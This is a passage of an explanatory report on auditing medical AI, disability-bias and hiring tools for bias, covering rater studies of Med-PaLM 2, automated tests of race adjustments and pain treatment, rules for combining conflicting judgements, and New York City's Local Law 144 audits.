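The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts (five with medical training) and 262 members of the US public, whom the study calls consumers. They gave 17,099 ratings in total. Each consumer judged only three answers, drawn from responses to both ordinary and adversarial questions, and had no say in what the study asked.

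### What the raters found

Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to 1,061 ordinary health questions. Physicians reported bias in a similar share of the EquityMedQA answers, 14.1%, but the two groups did not always notice the same things. On the US health questions, equity experts more often reported that an answer was inaccurate for some groups or left them out. Physicians reported more bias than equity experts in answers to the ordinary questions and to the model's own red-teaming questions. On the human-written counterfactual pairs, equity experts reported bias in 18.3% of cases and physicians in 12.7%.

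The detailed form, which listed six kinds of bias, led raters to report substantially more bias than in an earlier Google study. That study had asked a single question about demographic bias on a 12-item form. Some of the increase may be false, however. The new form had no separate place to mark an answer as poor, so raters may have recorded other faults as bias.

Consumers reported the most bias. On the mixed questions, they reported it in 43% of their ratings, compared with 22% for equity experts and 8% for physicians. The order was the same when the researchers counted only answers that a majority of raters had flagged. According to the preprint of *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 or over, and Black consumers reported it more often than White consumers. Consumers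 may have drawn on experiences that the professionals lacked, or they may have chosen "biased" out of caution when they could not judge the medicine. The results are consistent with either explanation, because nobody had established which answers were biased.

Questions written by people generally drew out more bias than questions written by the model. The two red-teaming sets give the fairest comparison, since both started from the same 121 failures, and there the model's questions drew out no more bias than the people's, and sometimes less. A model can produce thousands of variations on a known fault, but in this study its variations were less effective at drawing out bias. Newer models might do better.

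In the pairwise task, raters compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary questions with answers written by physicians. They mostly saw no difference in bias, but when they did, they more often thought the physician's answer was more biased. An automated test that treats one physician's answer as correct could therefore reward a model for copying that physician's bias.

### What the raters missed

To check the raters, the researchers used nine questions with well-known wrong answers, taken from a 2023 study by Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues about long-standing false beliefs in medicine, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin. Omiye's team asked four commercial models each question five times, and every model repeated some debunked race-based medical claims, as Young and Matthews report in their review of earlier audits.

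Google's researchers put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2 and had five physicians and five equity experts rate each answer. Some answers were good. All five equity experts found no bias in the one describing race as a social construct, for instance. But another answer repeated the false claim about skin thickness, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Google's older model, Med-PaLM, had correctly answered that skin thickness is unrelated to skin colour. Yet when the equity experts compared the two models' answers, two of the five judged the false one less biased and only one preferred the correct one.

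Most raters also failed to flag formulas that use race to estimate kidney function. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Older equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, an adjustment that specialists have since dropped.

When the researchers asked Med-PaLM 2 how to calculate the estimate, it gave an equation that multiplies the result by 1.210 if the patient is Black. In another answer, it said that 60 or higher is normal. Suppose a patient's result is 55 before the adjustment, which would call for further tests:

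55 × 1.210 = 66.6

With the adjustment, the same patient appears healthy. The model also got the adjustment wrong. The 2009 version of the equation it named uses a factor of 1.159, and the current version doesn't adjust for race.

An equation doesn't seem biased to a reader who doesn't know that the standard has changed. The raters also worked quickly. The typical physician and the typical equity expert each spent a little over a minute per item, and one physician rated 3,006 items. Google's researchers suggest that fatigue, or having to look for so many things, may have made raters less likely to notice bias, and that the study may therefore understate how much there was. Nine questions are too few to estimate what share of faults people miss, but the errors were well known, and the raters were trained professionals who knew they were looking for bias.

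Raters also disagreed about which answers were biased. The researchers used two measures of agreement, both of which give 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. On whether an answer was biased at all, physicians scored 0.74 on Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to say yes or no, but only 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how often raters actually say yes. The kappa score implies that two physicians gave the same verdict on about 87% of answers. But physicians said "biased" in only about 8% of their ratings, and two physicians who flagged answers at random at that rate would have agreed about 86% of the time. Equity experts scored 0.40 on kappa and 0.12 on alpha, and consumers scored 0.52 and 0.02. People with different experience may reasonably disagree about bias, so these low scores don't prove that the raters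 were careless, but they do mean that an audit's findings could change with its raters.

### A program that measures the kidney adjustment

The fault that most raters missed is one that a program can measure precisely. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, created 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, each either Black or White. They gave every patient to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for an estimate of kidney function. They then found the equation that best fitted each model's answers, using the same structure as the medical one:

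estimate = constant × creatinine term × age term × sex term × race term

The race term is 1 for White patients, and for Black patients it shows how far the model raises or lowers the estimate when everything else is the same. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the researchers could calculate each term with ordinary linear regression.

GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients, close to the 15.9% added by the abandoned 2009 equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 22.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro added only 0.8%. With so many patients, the margins of error were well under one percentage point. The team also found that the models adjusted estimates of lung function by race, a practice that professional guidelines have rejected.

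Han and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, so these figures don't describe current ones. Their method would be easy to repeat on a new model, but the program measured the effect of race only because the researchers knew about the old equation and included race among the inputs.

### The pain-management test

Young and Matthews ran a more recent automated test in November 2026 to see whether language models share a well-documented bias of human doctors. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients. The two researchers, who were independent of the models' developers, tested 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and a few others. The commercial models were smaller versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the companies' best.

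Each model acted as a doctor and read a case about a patient in pain. Six cases were new, drafted with a language model and edited by one of the researchers, and 50 came from Q-Pain, an existing set written by a clinician. The researchers presented every case with eight identities, combining four racial groups with two sexes. In one condition the case stated the patient's race and sex, and in the other a name suggested them. The model rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. For the Q-Pain cases, it chose whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The researchers compared the model's answers for each patient with its answers for a White man with the same case.

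In a pilot, when a case included the patient's own pain rating, the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. The test would have missed any bias because the models were not assessing the pain. The researchers removed the ratings and described the patient's behaviour instead, such as pacing or guarding a leg.

The main tests produced 58,080 responses, and no difference between patients remained after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings for 237 of 238 comparisons, and a gap of more than 10 percentage points in opioid offers for 229 of 238. With a less strict correction, applied within each model, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's.

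Recommendations varied much more between models than between patients. The share of White men for whom a model recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model. Even the same model, Gemma 3, recommended the high dose about 24 percentage points more often on a commercial service at higher numerical precision than on the researchers' own computer. A hospital that relies on a published audit should therefore check that its own set-up matches the one audited.

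This is good evidence that these models do not rate minority patients' pain lower in short cases like these, but weaker evidence about treatment. The Q-Pain reference answer is always to offer an opioid at the low dose, so the cases cannot show whether a model treats groups differently when patients should not receive one. More than half of the model configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men, so no other group could have been offered one much more often.

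The program also scored only the rating, the offer and the dose. Each response included a one-sentence explanation, which the researchers saved but did not analyse. If a model had offered two patients the same dose but warned about addiction for only one, the program would have recorded no difference.

Automated tests of other clinical tasks have found larger effects. Young and Matthews cite their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Some of those changes may be random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In the pain test, changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did.

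### Clinicians who read the whole answer

In the palliative care audit by Akhras and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended opioids for both dying patients but raised fears of addiction only for the Hispanic one, a difference the pain test could not record. Three physicians used EquityMedQA's rating forms to judge 84 pairs of answers about patients who differed in ethnicity, age or diagnosis. In 91% of their ratings, they said that both patients should receive the same advice. Most of the paired answers differed in content, but the physicians reported bias in only 26% of ratings. A program that treated every difference in content as bias would therefore have reported far more bias than the physicians did.

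Specialist knowledge mattered even more in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (2025). Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues interviewed Stanford clinicians who treat LGBTQIA+ patients, then wrote 38 prompts, 21 of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. They tested four models from May 2024, including Secure GPT, which Stanford Medicine provides to its staff. Because the team also worked at Stanford, the audit was external only for the other three models.

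Three medical trainees judged the responses, using criteria they had agreed on with specialists. Depending on the model, they found 43% to 62% of responses inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47% to 65% when it did not. They found more serious bias in the content of the responses than a comparison of these rates would show. Claude 3 Haiku cited a man's history of male sexual partners as one reason to consider COVID-19 for his cough and runny nose. Gemini 1.5 Flash advised a trans man to consider freezing his sperm before taking testosterone, though trans men do not produce sperm.

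Other faults were omissions. No model suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections, for a bisexual man who had recently had sex without a condom. Comparing the models with one another could not have revealed this, because they all made the same omission. The reviewers also caught responses that wrongly justified using race in estimates of kidney function, a fault that most of Google's raters had not flagged. The reviewers had far fewer responses to read than Google's raters, and they knew what to look for because they had helped write the prompts. That knowledge may also have led them to see biases they expected.

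Both audits appeared in 2025 or 2026 but tested models from 2024, and all the judges were clinicians or trainees. Akhras and colleagues recommend adding patients, who might recognise bias less apparent to healthcare providers. Google's consumer study suggests that patients would report more bias than physicians do, but it doesn't show whether they would catch the errors that physicians miss.

### Which faults each method caught

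| Fault | People who read the answers | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid advice mentions addiction only for a Hispanic patient | All three palliative care physicians caught it | The pain test could not catch it, because it did not score explanations |
| The model accepts a prejudiced question | Physicians in the palliative care audit caught this more than any other fault | Neither the pain test nor the kidney test could catch it, because neither asked such questions |
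| The model raises kidney estimates for Black patients | Most of Google's raters missed it, but the Stanford trainees caught it | Han and colleagues measured its size in three models |
| The model says that Black and White skin differ in thickness | Four in five of Google's raters missed it | Neither test asked about it |
| The model advises a trans man to freeze sperm | The Stanford trainees caught it | Neither test asked about it, but a program with a list of correct answers could catch it |
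| The model rates one group's pain 0.15 points higher on average | Nobody could see this by reading single answers | The pain test found it in one model, though not after the strictest correction |

Several of the gaps in the last column are limits of these particular tests. A program could ask about skin thickness and search the answers for the false claim, once somebody had suggested looking for it. A second language model could also check the explanations, although when Abeliuk and colleagues used a model to score advice, its scores agreed only loosely with people's. The limit on human auditors is firmer, because a clinician who reads that a patient's pain is 7 out of 10 cannot know that the model would have rated it 8 for someone else. Even a reader who sees both answers needs many more pairs to tell a pattern from chance.

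The table does not show which method finds more bias overall, because the human audits and automated tests covered different models and tasks. The human audits mostly covered models from 2023 and 2024, while the pain test used several released since then. Young and Matthews think that newer training has probably removed the most direct form of this bias, at least in short tasks, but they also say that their fixed format may have suppressed a bias that longer answers would reveal. They published all 58,080 responses, including the explanations that nobody has scored. Clinicians and patients could rate a sample of these, so that their judgements could be compared directly with the program's results on the same answers.

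## Whose judgement counts when auditors disagree?

If clinicians and patients rated the same model answers, they would disagree about some of them, and somebody would have to decide what to report in the audit. The right decision depends on why they disagree.

Sometimes a rater makes a mistake. Google's raters who passed a race-adjusted kidney formula were wrong by the current medical standard, and an auditor can correct their ratings by checking that standard.

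Raters may also disagree because they know different things. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), people judged a comment claiming that a blind person can't have light-sensitive migraines. One disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some vision. A rater who didn't know that could easily take the comment for a fact, so the auditor should share the explanation with the other raters and let them rate the comment again.

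Two people who know the same facts can still disagree about whether a chatbot should praise a disabled user for staying positive, because one finds the praise kind and the other finds it patronising. More information won't settle this, so the auditor has to report both views or say whose view decides. Auditors can't tell from a score alone whether people disagree about facts or values, so they need to ask for reasons too.

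### Measuring agreement

Audits often sum up agreement in a single figure, and the choice of figure matters a great deal. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers. Each flags five as biased, but they have only one flagged answer in common:

| | Rater B flags it | Rater B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 1 | 4 |
| Rater A does not | 4 | 91 |

The raters agree on 92 answers out of 100. Randolph's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two measures of agreement that Google's researchers used, give these ratings very different scores.

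Kappa treats a guess as a coin toss, so guessers would agree half the time. It is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

(0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

Alpha starts from disagreement, and estimates chance from the ratings themselves. The two raters gave 200 ratings, of which 10 were flags. If we drew two of those ratings at random, the probability of getting one flag and one non-flag would be:

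2 × 10 × 190 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.0955

The raters actually disagreed on 8% of answers, which is only slightly better:

1 − (0.08 ÷ 0.0955) = 0.16

Both calculations are correct. Kappa is high because neither rater flagged 91 of the answers. Alpha is low because the raters flagged nine answers between them and agreed on only one. When bias is rare, alpha gives a better idea of whether a different pair of raters would have reported the same faults, but it is unstable when there are few flags. If each rater had still flagged five answers but they had agreed on two, alpha would have risen to 0.37 and kappa only to 0.88.

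Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions when it falls between 0.667 and 0.8. Those thresholds make sense when each item has a right answer, which isn't the case in a dispute about values.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Imagine that three raters each have a 0.2 probability of flagging any answer, independently of one another. An auditor could count an answer as biased if anyone flags it, or only if at least two raters do:

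Any flag: 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

Majority: (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The same ratings could therefore support a report that half the answers are biased or that a tenth are. Real raters tend to notice the same blatant faults, which narrows the gap between these figures, but it can still be large.

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, provide a real example. The three work at Microsoft, and they tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4, so the audit was external for only two of the models. They used 175 prompts about disability, some hostile and some ordinary. Four people, whose experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, judged the 525 answers, with two people rating each one. The pairs disagreed on 143 answers, or 27%. A fifth person, who knew red teaming but had no lived experience of disability, settled those disputes.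 The number of harmful answers depends on the rule:

| Rule | Harmful answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flagged it | 67 | 12.8% |
| Both flagged it, or one did and the fifth rater agreed | 124 | 23.6% |
| Either rater flagged it | 210 | 40.0% |

The raters agreed most about stereotypes and physical danger, such as telling a blind cook to touch a hot pan to check an egg. They agreed least about pity and "erasure", or ignoring a disability where it is relevant. Kim and colleagues think that disabled people really differ over these harms, because the same instructions produced agreement elsewhere. That is plausible, but each of these two categories contained only about 30 answers.

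The team also reports that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the harm. Overall, the fifth rater flagged 40% of the disputed answers. The original raters' rate on those answers was 50% by definition, so the overall difference is modest. Results from one person also can't show how a lack of lived experience affects a rater's judgement.

### Disabled raters compared with others

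In a larger comparison, Phutane and colleagues asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, on a scale of 1 to 10. Disabled raters gave an average of 7.15 to the 175 comments that the researchers had classed as ableist, while non-disabled raters gave them 6.19. Both groups gave the other 25 comments about 2.2, so the disabled raters weren't simply scoring everything higher. However, the researchers had found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, so some of the difference is unsurprising.

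The researchers asked four general language models, all since replaced, to rate the same comments. The models' average ratings for the ableist comments ranged from 5.49 to 8.23. Claude gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled raters gave it 1.33. An auditor who relied on Claude's ratings might have recorded that comment as prejudiced.

But disabled people don't all agree. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, collected ratings from 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, this time from 0 to 10. "It's amazing how positive you are!" scored 5.28 among the Americans, many of whom found such remarks condescending, but 1.63 among the Indians, who generally took them as encouragement. "Are you sure your partner loves you?" scored 0.67 in the United States and 8.13 in India. The Americans thought it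 rude but said it could apply to anyone, while an Indian participant said such comments make disabled people wonder whether a partner stays out of pity.

Only a few people rated each comment, so the scores for individual comments are rough. But the overall averages for the ableist comments, 6.47 and 6.97, were close enough to hide disagreements like these.

People with the same kind of disability also disagree. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories written by GPT-4o. Each read a story about a character with a disability like their own. Agreement was low in all seven disability groups, between 0.18 and 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters. In one story, a blind woman feels "a sense of accomplishment" after making coffee. A third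 of participants thought this ableist because it treats an everyday task as an achievement, but a majority vote would have dropped their objection.

Smith and colleagues combined the participants' comments and showed them to more than 100 other disabled people, alongside GPT-4o's own comments on the same stories. These reviewers thought an AI had written both sets. They agreed with both sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's and 23.4% preferred the human ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's comments were easier to follow. GPT-4o had also drafted summaries of the human comments for the researchers to edit, so the comparison doesn't fully separate human work from the model's. Still, the result suggests that affected people may judge an audit partly on how clearly it is written.

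### What a crowd puts first

An auditor with hundreds of findings also has to decide which to investigate first. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a crowd this question in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 in each group. Each invented person chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose an action.

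They found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. Their program rewrote scenarios that showed no gap and tried again, so the total doesn't measure how common such gaps are. The model was also playing a role, and its behaviour may differ from that of an agent acting for a real user.

The researchers then recruited 500 US adults through Prolific, an online research platform, as a general crowd rather than as members of one affected group. Participants saw pairs drawn from 306 of the cases and made 8,010 choices about which case in a pair more deserved a review for bias. When several people saw the same pair, they made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet their combined choices marked 70 cases as clearly higher or lower priority, compared with about 17 expected from random choices, which suggests that a crowd can have a collective view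 even when its members often disagree.

Participants gave priority to decisions with serious consequences and to situations that many people face. One chose a case about a rash over one about name tags because irritated skin could be a sign of illness. Participants were also more concerned when every member of a group made the same choice, which looked like stereotyping. The top-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview, and the bottom one was about extending a child's bedtime reading.

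The size of the gap mattered much less. It correlated weakly with priority in cases about political views (0.26) and hardly at all in cases about race or gender identity. Written explanations from 88 participants suggest a reason. In cases about race, people often asked whether race should affect the choice at all, and if it shouldn't, even a small gap is objectionable. They were more willing to accept that liberals and conservatives behave differently, so a political gap had to be large before it looked wrong. The correlations may also be low partly because the researchers had already removed cases with small gaps.

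Some participants accepted gaps that matched their own stereotypes. In one case, the model's female characters were more likely than its male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". A third participant doubted a result in which men called their children's caregivers more often than women did, saying women are "more attentive to children's needs". Of 451 explanations, the researchers counted 13 that used a stereotype to defend a gap and nine that rejected a gap because it contradicted one. That is a small share, but people may not write down all their reasons.

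Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority. A case in which every non-binary character chose to make their own name tag ranked 276th out of 306. Non-binary people would be heavily outnumbered in any general crowd, so voters could easily overlook a stereotype they would want reviewed. Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities a case portrays and recording dissent alongside the rankings.

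*Beyond Bias Detection* gives a more optimistic account of what ordinary people can contribute. Its 110 participants, also from Prolific, first passed a short quiz on AI bias and saw a fictional social worker audit a hiring tool. Each then judged up to three of 13 written scenarios about government AI systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing, without testing a working system. They rated the risk of a mistake, named groups that the system might harm and chose which group its developers should focus on.

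Participants rated the risk of immigration fraud detection at an average of 4.33 out of 5, and that of managing renewable energy at 3.20. Some people consistently saw more risk than others, but age, gender, income and minority status did not predict who they were. The researchers call this pattern "principled subjectivity", meaning that people apply steady values while adapting to each case. They argue that a good auditor should expose conflicts between values as well as find errors.

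For 81.5% of the responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected, but on average they named only about half of the expected groups. They often missed age and gender. But the researchers drew up the list of expected groups themselves. When participants named sexual orientation, which wasn't on the list for any scenario, they may have been wrong or noticed something the researchers had missed.

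Shared principles did little to settle disagreements either. About 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but about half also agreed that an algorithm should focus only on its main goals, without considering people's needs or well-being.

### Rules for combining judgements

*Jury Learning*, a 2022 proposal for training models on conflicting human labels, treats choosing whose views to reflect as a value judgement that developers should make openly. It also warns that people who reuse a dataset may not know that anyone dissented. Auditors face the same choice, and they have at least five options.

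A majority vote filters out individual mistakes, and a developer can't dismiss the result as one person's opinion. But it also discards knowledge that only a few auditors have. Most of Google's raters missed the false claim about skin thickness, so a majority vote would not have flagged it.

Counting every answer that at least one rater flagged would have caught that error. This is a good way to choose which answers to recheck, but a poor way to estimate how much bias there is, because the total rises with the number of raters. If each rater independently flags 20% of answers, the share with at least one flag rises from 48.8% with three raters to 89.3% with ten. Smith and colleagues compromised by keeping a phrase if at least two people had flagged it for a similar reason.

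Reporting each group's results separately would show the difference between Indian and American raters that an average hides. But every group needs enough raters, and people rarely fit into just one. About three-quarters of Smith and colleagues' participants had more than one disability. Separate results also don't settle what a hospital should do when the groups disagree.

Deliberation lets raters correct mistakes and share what they know before they decide. For *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of disability bias in hiring conversations written by language models, three of the researchers labelled 60 conversations over three rounds and resolved their disagreements through discussion. But the most confident or senior person may prevail, and the final label won't show that anyone disagreed. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the ratings from before the discussion. *Beyond Bias Detection* recommends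 group deliberation, but its participants worked alone, so the study provides no evidence that deliberation improves an audit.

Affected people's judgements arguably deserve extra weight because they live with the consequences. *DisaBench* went furthest, letting disabled contributors veto any proposed category of harm that they didn't find meaningful. But someone still has to decide who counts as affected and how much extra weight to give them. Extra weight makes most sense in disputes about values, such as whether praise is patronising, and much less for questions such as which kidney formula is current, which patients can't answer from experience.

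An auditor can combine these rules, for example by collecting every flag, having specialists check the facts and then reporting disputes about values by group. Choosing the method before seeing the ratings prevents the auditor from picking whichever gives the more convenient total. Publishing every individual rating would let readers try other rules, but it can expose the raters. Kim and colleagues are withholding individual ratings to protect the privacy of a very small team. An auditor who does this can still publish the totals under each rule.

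## Does passing a required audit show that a hiring tool is fair?

Lawmakers can avoid disputes between raters by requiring auditors to report a calculation instead of a judgement. New York City did this with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers who use automated hiring tools must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results, which are mainly impact ratios.

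Strictly speaking, no tool can fail this audit. Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance* reports the city's position that the law does not "require any specific actions based on" the results. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied as fully as one who publishes 1.0, although a rejected applicant might use the low ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim. "Passing" can only mean that the published ratios look good, which they can even when the tool treats many applicants unfairly.

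### What the auditor has to measure

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that employers must commission the audit, post a summary of it online, and tell candidates that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, or how it scores them, and converts the rates into impact ratios. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* that auditors need separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A tool that favoured Black men and white women over Black women and white men could show equal rates for each race and each sex, and only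 the combined ratios would reveal the disparity.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bases the audit on the race, ethnicity and sex categories in the workforce reports that employers send to the federal government, so the audit leaves out disability and age. If a résumé screener marked people down for volunteering with a disability charity, its published ratios could still be perfect.

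The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position. If an employer uses a tool to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply, the people it passes over will not appear in any ratio.

The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good candidates. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter objected that fairness cannot be reduced to an impact ratio and that an auditor must consider whether the scores are valid. The objection is sound, because a tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would produce ratios close to 1.0 in a large enough sample but would be unfair to everyone who was qualified for the job. Burrows writes that the question for a screening device under US civil rights law has always been "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

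Many employers may never commission an audit. Under New York City's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An adviser quoted in ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* said that several clients put audits aside after the city adopted this definition because they considered people sufficiently involved in their decisions. Employers make that assessment themselves, and applicants cannot check it.

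### Few complaints and missed violations

In June 2025 the head of DCWP told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She also said it had not received many complaints under the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and operators misdirected 75% of them, so they never reached DCWP. The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff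 found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

Those figures measure compliance with the law, not how many of the 32 companies used biased tools, but they show that a published audit may have received little scrutiny. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that DCWP had not checked whether its complaints system was picking up the relevant calls, and had made too little use of technical help from another city office.

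DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and counts algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should catch more employers who skip the audit or do it badly, but it won't make the impact ratio a better measure.

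### How pooling hides a gap

Many employers buy hiring tools from the same few vendors, and a vendor may give an auditor the combined records of all its clients. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the danger with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose that 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job:

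| Jobs | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Finance | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) | 0.5 |
| Both together | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 1.0 |

In finance, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold. In the warehouse, white applicants fall below it, with a ratio of 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. The two gaps cancel out when the auditor combines the jobs, so the published ratio is 1.0. But the higher selection rate for Black applicants in warehouse jobs does not help those who apply for finance jobs.

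Pooling can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. A tool might recommend 60% of all warehouse applicants and 20% of all finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants apply for finance jobs, the pooled rates are 28% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.54.

### The Stanford study of 4 million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the first kind of error in real data. The study used records from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tools, covering 3,372,132 people who submitted 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data, which gave this external audit far more access than most, but could not edit or veto the research.

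The tool used classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, rather than a language model. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with those of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 were "not recommended". The researchers treat this as a rejection because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could not read them all.

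With all the applications pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. No racial group had a ratio below 0.8, as the company's own researchers had already reported. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. The results looked much worse:

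| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio with all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

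Grouping the positions by broad occupation still hid some of the adverse impact on Black applicants. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, even though individual positions in management, finance, computing and law also had adverse impact.

These gaps appeared even though the games contain no names or addresses and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The study doesn't establish why only some positions had a gap. It also doesn't show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not tell whether the screens were justified or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

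Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions where too few had done so. They could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and they expect that they undercounted the harm as a result. The shortage of data for individual positions is the best argument for some pooling, because an employer that hires for a post once a year will never have enough applicants for a meaningful ratio.

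Even so, New York City appears to allow far more pooling than that argument justifies. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's rules as allowing a vendor to give an auditor data from several employers, and the official worked example merges all of it. An auditor who merged the pymetrics data this way would have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, in line with existing US employment guidelines.

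### When the same people are rejected everywhere

An impact ratio compares groups, so it cannot show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. If two employers each reject half of their applicants and make unrelated decisions, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. If the employers instead use one model that gives each person the same score, half will be rejected by both. The impact ratios could be 1.0 in either case.

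Bommasani and colleagues identified 42 pymetrics models that more than one company used. The models usually differed between employers, but they drew on the same games, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could have those results count in every application that used pymetrics during that time.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). This is a rough estimate, but when the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate, they also found that total rejection was more common than expected by chance for every number of applications. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected by all of them.

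The team ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejection was about as common in that experiment as expected by chance. Those companies probably used a mixture of human and automated screening from different suppliers, so the contrast suggests that the shared vendor was the cause. However, the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks, and the researchers had to treat similar résumés as one person's.

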